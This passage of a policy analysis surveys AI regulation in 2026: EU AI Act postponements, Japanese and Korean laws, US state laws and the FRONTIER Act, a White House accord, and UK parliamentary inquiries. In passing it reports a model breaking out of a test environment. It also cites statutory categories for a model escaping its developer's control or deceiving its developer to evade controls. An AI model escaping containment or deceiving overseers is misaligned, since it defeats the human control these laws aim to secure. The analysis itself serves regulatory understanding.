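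The Commission's best textual argument is that Article 55 explicitly includes risks from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But a court may decide that this duty covers development only for models that eventually reach the market, since the research exemption would otherwise protect very little.

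A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico offered a compromise. The rules would not apply during testing, but they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On this interpretation, a developer has a financial reason to contain its model, but the AI Office could not inspect the containment beforehand, which makes this a poor way to prevent an irreversible accident.

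The Act may still cover some unreleased models that developers use internally. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the duties can apply to models used for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A developer that relied on an unreleased model to run its commercial service might therefore have to comply before any customer could use the model directly. The wording less clearly covers a model used only in a security test.

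### The 2026 postponement

The EU postponed many of the rules for AI in use, though those for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. The AI Act classes systems as "high-risk" if they help make decisions in fields such as employment, education, policing and essential services, or serve as safety components in certain products. The European Commission proposed amendments after consultations in 2025 revealed problems with implementing the Act. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on this "Digital Omnibus on AI" on 7 May 2026, and the European Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Matheson, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*, 2026).

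| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate child abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
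| High-risk systems used on their own | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement supports the view that statutes are slow and costly to apply. A job applicant in Europe rejected by biased software must wait until the end of 2027 for the Act's protections against high-risk systems, more than three years after the law entered into force. Companies that prepared for the original date spent money earlier than they needed to, and those that did nothing gained from the delay. Others may now expect the next deadline to move too. Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discussed, considers the Act a faltering example because the EU has repeatedly delayed it and enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

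The other view is that the amendments show legislators can correct a statute. They changed the dates by recorded vote and added a ban in response to "nudifier" apps, which produce fake naked images of real people. They gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising certain systems built on general-purpose models, including some where one company develops both the model and the system. By contrast, when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, no outside body could vote on the change or block it.

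Both views are right about different parts of the Act. The delay is good evidence that detailed rules for thousands of uses take longer to apply than legislators expect. It is weak evidence against a law for frontier developers, because the EU applied their rules on schedule. A short British bill covering a handful of companies would be much more like those rules than the delayed ones. But because the Act is easy to amend, companies that dislike a duty can lobby for another postponement instead of complying.

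### Japan and South Korea

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025 and brought it fully into force that September. Its main purpose is to encourage the development and use of AI. The Act set up a headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to adopt a national AI plan. Businesses must cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then offer guidance or advice, but the Act sets no penalty for companies that ignore the advice.

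The Japanese law lets officials question companies, but the law's only consequences are informal, such as bad publicity or losing the government's goodwill. In practice it is closer to Britain's light-touch regime than to the EU's statute. However, it does give officials a statutory basis for investigating, and a future government could add penalties without designing a new system. Other Japanese laws, such as those on copyright and personal data, still apply to AI and carry their own sanctions.

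South Korea's AI Basic Act is more demanding than Japan's law. Parliament passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are using generative AI, and must manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care, energy and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

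The highest fine is 30 million won, or roughly US$20,000. A company can incur it by failing to give users the required notice, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an order from the minister to correct or stop a violation. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so the first could not come before January 2027.

The fine that Larkspur might owe in Europe is thousands of times the Korean maximum. The Korean fine alone can hardly deter a frontier developer. The minister's power to order a company to stop could matter much more, particularly if the company has customers or data centres in South Korea. The grace period gives smaller firms time to learn the rules and officials time to discover which duties are unclear. But it also means that the law's first year will provide little evidence of how companies behave when they can be fined.

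### How twenty jurisdictions regulate general-purpose AI

Schwab and colleagues examined how far binding rules had spread beyond the countries that build the most capable models. They chose twenty "middle powers", including the EU, that had influence over AI but no frontier developer. They defined a frontier developer as one that had trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Californian law. The study excluded the United States and China. France and Canada fell just short of having a frontier developer.

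The team read laws, regulatory guidance, codes of practice, national strategies and proposed legislation. It recorded individual provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. It also recorded confirmed gaps in each jurisdiction's rules, to distinguish them from gaps in the research. Local experts helped check the results, which are current as of 30 July 2026.

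Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of provisions were in binding law. Eleven had at least one provision in every area, but only five of those had more than one in each. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Like AISI, almost every public body that evaluated models lacked the power to act on its findings.

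Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. About four in five of the institutions involved had received their mandates before such models became a concern, and they mostly supervised organisations that used AI. A bank regulator, for example, can punish a bank whose chatbot misleads customers but may have no authority over the company that trained the model. Prohibitions concerned what a person did with a system nearly four times as often as what the system could do.

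The 22% figure counts a minor reporting rule and a power to ban a model equally, and a government can lower its own percentage by publishing more guidance. If a country had 10 binding provisions and 10 voluntary ones, half would be binding. Adding 20 voluntary provisions would reduce the share to a quarter, even though companies would have the same legal duties. The study is also a working paper whose dataset is still changing. The absence of any binding evaluation duty outside the EU is more informative, because it does not depend on how many guidelines each government has written.

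Leicht thinks middle powers should accept much of this pattern and concentrate on how organisations use AI, because they have little leverage over American or Chinese developers. Deployers are easier to regulate because they have local staff, customers and licences. But a hospital that uses a model cannot retrain it to remove a dangerous ability, and a criminal can use the same model without going through the hospital. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close some of the gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement on which abilities to prohibit. However, developers may withdraw their models from a country with a small market rather than open them to its inspectors.

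## 2025 to 2026: state laws, a federal bill and a voluntary accord in the United States

Congress had passed no law for frontier developers by early December 2026, so their first binding duties in the United States came from the states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and leaving the state would be much harder than avoiding a small country's rules by not selling there. President Trump's administration has tried to displace state AI laws while relying on voluntary arrangements with the companies.

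### What the state laws require

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors and remain able to shut a model down. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that relies mainly on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and legislators later amended, follows SB 53 closely. Illinois has a related law, SB 315.

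| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
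| Compulsory outside audit | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can enforce | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. If it doesn't, the attorney general can take it to court, which nobody could do over the White House or Seoul commitments. But the developer still writes the framework. Larkspur, the fictional developer from the earlier examples, could raise its limit for successful mock break-ins from 25% to 40%, and no California official could refuse the change as long as Larkspur published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

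Neither state routinely sends anyone to check whether a company's reports are true, although SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers.

Californian legislators have also considered who should check AI systems. An early version of SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. An early version of AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about them. Overseeing auditors makes certification much safer, since a certificate that protects a company in court could do harm if the certifier was careless or too close to its client.

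### Attempts to displace state law

The administration first tried to get Congress to block state AI laws while offering little to replace them. A provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large tax and spending package, would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on those laws. In July 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, forced a vote on the provision, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Worker and consumer groups had argued that the moratorium would take away tools the states were already using. A later attempt to preempt state AI laws through the annual defence bill also failed.

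Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so he threatened the states' funding instead. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, separately opposed efforts by the federal communications regulator to preempt state AI laws. By June 2026, the administration's campaign had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast.

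Only Congress could displace the state laws securely, and the 99–1 vote suggested that it would want something in return.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed such an exchange. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, it would have placed federal duties on developers that had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue.

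The draft focused on "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to occur in one of three ways: the model helped someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with non-public information; it carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it escaped the control of its developer or user.

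Each large developer would have had to publish a safety framework within a year and follow it, and to publish its risk assessments before or when it released a new model. It would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's testing body, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement about one that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

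The main advance over SB 53 was independent verification. Every six months, a private organisation licensed by the center would have examined the developer's records, systems and staff to check whether the developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. If the verifier later discovered that an approval no longer held, it would have had seven days to tell the center, and the developer would have had seven more days to respond.

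The standard for "good enough" was a comparison of benefits and risks. Mitigation was acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. One simple way to apply this is to let B be the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do. The model passes if

B > pH

Suppose a verifier expects $20 billion in benefits from a model, and a catastrophe would do $500 billion of harm. The model passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 4%. Nuclear regulators work with far lower probabilities. The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. The company's customers may get most of the benefits while other people bear much of the risk. Ministers would decide how much risk to accept under the Commons committee's design for Britain. The American draft would have left much of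 that judgment to a private verifier, although the government could have set minimum requirements.

A company that broke these rules would have faced a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US Attorney General and any state attorney general who had opted to receive the reports could have sued and asked a court to order compliance, but no official could have suspended a dangerous model directly.

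States would have lost their power to regulate development as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have had a year to publish their frameworks and hire verifiers. For up to a year, California could not have enforced SB 53's framework rules and the federal replacements would not yet have applied. The duties and the preemption would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, so each developer might have gone through only about four rounds of verification.

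Two large technology trade associations and a few members of both parties supported the draft. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, objected to the preemption, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". They rejected it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

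### What survives in the FRONTIER Act

The draft might have had to pass through eight House committees as a single bill, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The frontier safety rules went into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on 23 July, just after the news that an OpenAI model had broken out of a test. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) presented that incident as a reason for Congress to act.

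| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a licensed verifier | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who needs only a compliance audit | Nobody | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
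| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to law enforcement | Unchanged |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Secretary of Commerce, for up to 45 or 90 days at a time |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | Unchanged, but $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating model development | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
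| Expiry | After three years | None in the sponsors' summary |

The bill keeps the draft's framework, verifiers and test of benefits against risks, but would require fewer companies to use a verifier. Suppose Larkspur earns $2 billion a year and has spent $4 billion on AI over three years. The June draft would have required a licensed verifier to judge whether Larkspur's 25% limit was safe. The FRONTIER Act would require only an annual compliance audit, in which the auditor would check whether the company had respected the limit but would not have to decide whether a model that breaks into a hospital network one time in four should be on sale.

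Larkspur would also have fewer incidents to report. The June draft counted any failure of a model's safeguards as a critical safety incident, so Larkspur would have had to report the criminal who got past its filter. The sponsors may have dropped this category because users defeat some safeguard on most models so often that officials could not have read all the reports. Under the new wording, a hospital attack that injured few people might not count. But the bill adds cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows the catastrophic risk is materially higher. Large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

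The power to suspend a model is the biggest change. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

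This power would clearly cover a model still in development, whereas the EU's AI Act leaves that question in doubt. It would also give a company a stronger financial reason to comply. In the earlier example, Larkspur lost €10 million for every week it held its model back. One continuing violation of the ordinary rules would cost it at most $7 million a week, so it might choose to pay the penalty. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $70 million a week, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

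A weakness of the bill is that the government could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, some of those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it. The European Commission can adjust its threshold for computing power without new legislation.

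The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than that in the June draft, which would have displaced a Californian law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Act would probably leave that law in force, because the law does not concern catastrophic risk. But the new preemption may last longer. In December a Utah legislator was still criticising a three-year freeze in the bill, although the sponsors' summary lists no expiry date. If the bill has none, state legislators could regain their powers over catastrophic risk only if Congress repealed part of the law.

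The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by 9 September. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again.

### Who would check the verifiers

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act favour its use of verifiers because Congress would not have to choose a testing method that might soon be obsolete. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill the most promising proposal so far because it deals with serious threats but lets the technical standards change. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, expects verifiers to compete by improving their methods and the government to withdraw the licences of those whose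 work fails in practice.

Competition could also make verifiers less rigorous, because a developer chooses and pays its own verifier and may prefer one that asks fewer questions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid credit-rating agencies to rate risky mortgage investments, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. The danger may be greater in AI because few companies would be large enough to need a verifier, so losing one client could ruin a verifier's business.

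To address this risk, the bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding, prove their independence from the industry and send each report to the government and the company at the same time. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had already identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. Congress's audit office would report on the market every year.

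There may also be too few qualified verifiers. The duty to hire one would begin a year after the government first licensed an organisation with capacity to take on the work. If no suitable organisation applied, or the government was slow to license one, the bill's strongest check would not take effect.

### The White House's voluntary arrangements

While the FRONTIER Act was in committee, the federal government dealt with frontier developers by agreement. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described the order as an important step. The framework was confidential, and in September campaigners wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public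 Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Some secrecy about test results is reasonable, since a report could show criminals how to misuse a model, but the rules of the review are less sensitive. Journalists and legislators cannot tell whether a company has broken an agreement if its terms are not public. The White House commitments of 2023 were just as voluntary, but their text was published, so Wang and colleagues could score companies against it.

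On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a public accord. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that the accord left open the possibility of later regulation, and that Trump had encouraged "self-policing" in the industry.

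An auditor and a board committee could help, because directors who receive a critical written report can no longer claim ignorance, and they can dismiss a chief executive. However, directors normally work for the company's owners rather than for the public. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes, so a committee that opposed him might not last long. The auditor can resign or refuse to sign a report, but has no power over a release.

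Nobody outside the companies can enforce the accord itself. Trump could criticise a company that broke it or favour its rivals for government contracts, though he has shown little wish to restrain the industry. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, could act if a company deceived its customers about safety, and state attorneys general have similar powers. Either would need to identify a specific false claim, which is hard when the promise is as general as having good internal controls.

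A stronger remedy may come from the state law that the administration wants to displace. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote a promise from the accord into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, California's attorney general could sue the company for breaking it. Preemption alone would remove this remedy, while the FRONTIER Act would replace it with a similar federal one.

### What the developers want

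Several companies that signed the voluntary accord had already asked for more than voluntary rules. In June, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Fortune that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic promised to accept evaluators whether or not its competitors did. Seven months earlier, it had dropped its pledge to pause because a pause by one company might achieve little. Coordination would answer that objection, but competitors who agree to delay products may break competition law, a risk that a statute would remove.

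A company can support regulation sincerely and still gain from it. A national law would bind its rivals, and if it also replaced stricter state rules, the company might face fewer duties overall. Its support for "national rules" is therefore hard to interpret until the company takes a position on specific duties and on how much state law should remain in force.

Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down. Trump has opposed anything that might hold the companies back, because he regards AI as essential to competing with other countries and to the stock market. His opposition makes a federal law less of a threat, so developers have less reason to make burdensome voluntary promises.

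### The argument about a patchwork

The industry's main argument for preemption is that fifty sets of rules would be expensive and sometimes contradictory. As an example, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told a conference that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they would need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He warned that the burden would be greatest for small firms, and that some might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult.

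Contradictory laws are a real problem that preempting frontier safety laws would not solve. Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would leave state rules on the use of AI in place, and the FRONTIER Act specifically preserves laws that protect children. The frontier safety laws apply mainly to a few very large companies. A developer can meet both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline by reporting within 72 hours. State laws would seriously conflict if, for example, one state required a developer to publish details that another required it to keep secret.

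The states reply that they acted because Congress did not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, called the states "laboratories of democracy", whose experiments Congress can learn from. The June draft supports his point, since much of its structure comes from SB 53. He also said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", so states that could not respond to new dangers might leave their residents exposed. But he conceded a substantial point by accepting that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks the FRONTIER Act covers.

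A federal minimum would satisfy many people on both sides. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave ordinary legal principles to settle any direct conflict. Companies would then have a national standard, but states could still go further, so some of the variation the industry wants to remove would remain. Letting states go further is easier to defend for disclosure than for decisions about releases, because a model banned in one state can still harm that state's residents from elsewhere.

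### The new Democratic majorities

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. By 1 December they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The result gives US politicians more reason to act on AI than British ministers have had, although people who voted against a local data centre did not necessarily want audits of frontier models.

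Trahan has already begun to use her party's stronger position. Politico reported that she was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may proceed without him. Her changes would win back Democrats who thought the June draft conceded too much, but could lose the Republican votes that made its passage plausible.

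Other Democrats want federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation or a compulsory "kill switch" to stop a system after a breach. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. A new House caucus on AI safety, led by members of both parties, plans to help write bills and to investigate incidents quickly for Congress. But in early December the Associated Press found no consensus on a bill's main contents or on preemption.

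Even a united Democratic Party could not pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would have to persuade at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. On the December figures, at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to vote with the Democrats. None of the three speakers on Keith's panel expected a comprehensive law within a year.

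From January, the new Democratic majorities will be able to investigate without Trump's consent. Their committee chairs can then subpoena AI companies, and members have promised inquiries into the companies and their ties to the White House. American committees can enforce a subpoena much more readily than a British select committee can enforce a summons, and most of the executives they want to question live in the United States. A committee could ask a signatory of the September accord for its auditor's reports and question the chief executive about them in public.

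The states may move even faster. Democrats gained six governorships and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. According to Keith, Fiefia plans to reintroduce a Utah bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Each new state law gives the companies another reason to want a federal law, so Congress can demand more in return for preemption.

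## January to September 2026: British committees on harm from AI in use

Since 2023 British ministers had defended light-touch regulation by arguing that existing regulators could deal with AI wherever organisations used it. In 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee tested that argument in finance, where regulators can already hold individual managers responsible. The Joint Committee on Human Rights did so across the whole economy, where someone harmed by AI may not know which regulator to approach.

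### Named managers in financial services

The Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January. The committee had spent almost a year on the subject and received 84 written submissions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee found that 75% of British financial firms were using AI. It criticised the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury for adopting a "wait-and-see approach", as quoted in Sagar's *Regulators and govt are ‘not doing enough’ to manage AI risks* (2026).

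Finance already had one of the strictest accountability rules in British business. After the 2008 crisis, the problem of many hands made it hard for regulators to punish individual bankers. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, addresses this by requiring a firm to assign each main area of its business in advance to a named senior manager, whom regulators must approve. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

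The regime meets every part of Bovens's definition of accountability, although nobody wrote it with AI in mind. Knowing what counts as "reasonable steps" is difficult. Suppose a bank's head of lending approves an AI tool that later turns away good applicants from certain postcodes. She tested it on last year's applications and accepted the supplier's assurances, but neither she nor the supplier knows how it weighs each fact. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's commentary *Senior managers liable under UK regulatory regime* treats the standard as uncertain in such cases. *AI in financial services*, an analysis by the law firm HFW, notes a concern that confusion about the rules could deter firms from using AI.

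The committee therefore asked the FCA to publish guidance before 2027 explaining what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI, and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee, as Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reported.

It also asked the FCA and the Bank to run stress tests for AI. In an ordinary stress test, the Bank describes a crisis, such as a collapse in house prices, and banks calculate whether they would survive it. An AI version might assume that many firms' trading systems, all built on the same model, sell the same assets at once. The senior managers regime is poorly suited to that danger because each firm's system might look sensible on its own.

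The committee's third request was for the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud providers under the Critical Third Parties Regime by the end of 2026. *Financial services exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks* (Jones, 2026) describes the regime, which lets the Treasury designate a company whose failure would endanger the financial system. Financial regulators can then supervise the services that the company sells to banks. The Treasury had designated no companies by January. This is one of the few British powers that could apply directly to an AI developer, though only for its role in finance. As with the gambling levy, ministers can use it without a new act.

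Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, replied on 1 April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), she rejected the phrase "wait and see" and described the Bank's approach as proactive. The committee published her letter on 16 April with replies from the FCA and the Treasury. The Treasury agreed that safe use of AI offered significant opportunities, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

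The Bank's objection is reasonable, because a regulator can watch a market closely without writing new rules for it. But outsiders cannot easily tell how closely a regulator is watching, while they can check whether the FCA has published its guidance and whether the Treasury has designated a supplier.

### Powers and budgets

On 4 February the Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence from Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). The committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records that an MP asked the regulators whether they needed more money, expertise or legal powers.

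Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said the regulator employed about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning and had the resources to keep up. Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the EHRC, said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to perform its legal duties. She called this a 35% cut after inflation. Ministers had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before the last spending review, but she said they had not done so with the EHRC.

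William Malcolm of the ICO thought the regulator already had enough powers over personal data. New legislation would also let it compel witnesses and require technical reports on AI systems at the companies' expense.

Stephenson's best example of weak oversight was the tax authority, HMRC, which had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the person had not permanently left. Some had returned overland from Ireland, and others had never taken their flight. The EHRC can demand evidence about a system that may discriminate, but Stephenson said it would need more money to do more work on social security.

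Computer Weekly's headline, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, fits the EHRC's evidence better than Ofcom's. Some gaps would remain however much money regulators had. Stephenson and Malcolm both confirmed that they could not veto a new AI product before launch. Ofcom cannot act against legal misinformation aimed at adults, whether or not AI generated it, because Parliament deliberately left it out of the Online Safety Act.

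### How liability reaches the deployer

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September, after ten evidence sessions. It concluded that British law mostly applies when an organisation uses AI, which leaves deployers responsible for faults that developers may have caused. The table shows how this happens, based on the regulators' evidence and a legal commentary, Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

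| Law | Whom it covers | Why it may miss the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Equality Act 2010 | Employers and providers of services to the public | A developer often deals only with other businesses |
| Human Rights Act 1998 | Public authorities | Nearly all AI developers are private companies |
| Strict product liability | Producers of defective products, even if they were not careless | It covers AI only in physical products, and only some kinds of harm |
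| Data protection law | Organisations that handle personal data | It does not cover harm unrelated to personal data |
| Contract law | The parties to the contract | The developer's terms may exclude its liability |

The committee said responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. It proposed a bill with heavier duties for riskier systems. The bill would ban some uses outright, and the committee suggested that these include subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and improper profiling or use of biometric data. Ministers would consult the public on the details. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them.

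Companies at every stage would also have to carry out due diligence by looking for risks to people's rights and acting on what they found. How much they had to do would depend on their role and how serious the risk was. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, developers would have to give deployers enough information to make their own checks. People would have a right to know when AI was significantly affecting them.

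The committee wanted a single independent body, created by statute, to receive complaints, carry out investigations and penalise companies that broke its mandatory codes. The body could test systems, order their withdrawal from the market, and order a remedy for an individual without that person having to pay for an expensive court case. For frontier models, the committee wanted a statutory AISI with compulsory testing, and a ban on developing systems that might escape human control.

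### A worker wrongly flagged for discipline

Among the harms the committee had heard about were AI tools that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Suppose a parcel company uses one on 10,000 warehouse staff, to find people who claim pay for time they did not work. A software firm built the tool on a model from Larkspur, the fictional developer in the earlier examples. Suppose also that 100 of the staff are cheating, and that the tool catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else:

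correctly flagged = 0.90 × 100 = 90

wrongly flagged = 0.02 × 9,900 = 198

The tool is right about nearly 98% of the staff, but 69% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. A manager who has heard only the first figure will trust the tool far too much.

Dana, one of the 198, has Crohn's disease and often has to leave her scanner idle while she goes to the toilet. Her manager sees a high score with no explanation and gives her a final written warning.

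Under current law, Dana first has to discover that the company used AI. The company must tell staff how it uses their data, but she may have received only a line in a long privacy notice. Data protection law gives people safeguards against important decisions that a machine makes alone, including a way to contest them. The company will reply that her manager made the decision. Dana can argue that he merely approved a score, but the committee found that the law needed to be clearer on this point.

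Her best claim is probably against her employer for disability discrimination. She would not have that claim if a broken scanner had caused the gaps in her record. She cannot claim unfair dismissal, because the company has not dismissed her.

She may also be unable to afford a claim. Stephenson told the committee about an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. He had struggled to find any remedy other than going to court, and could not have paid for the case without the EHRC's help.

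If Dana wins, the parcel company pays. It may not be able to recover the money from the software firm, whose contract excludes liability, and Larkspur has no part in the case. The other 197 workers get nothing unless they bring their own claims, and the tool stays on sale.

Under the committee's proposals, the company would have to tell Dana about the tool. The software firm would have to look for risks before selling it, and a test on people with medical conditions would probably have exposed the problem. If the bill classed the tool as high-risk, the firm would also need approval to sell it. If the tool used a camera to judge whether workers looked bored, the ban on inferring emotions might cover that feature.

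Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reported that the committee thought a "human in the loop" was not enough if that person lacked the information or independence to question the result. Dana's manager would therefore need to see when and why the scanner had stopped, and be free to ignore the score. If he still got it wrong, Dana could take her complaint to the new body, which might notice similar complaints from other warehouses and order the firm to withdraw the tool.

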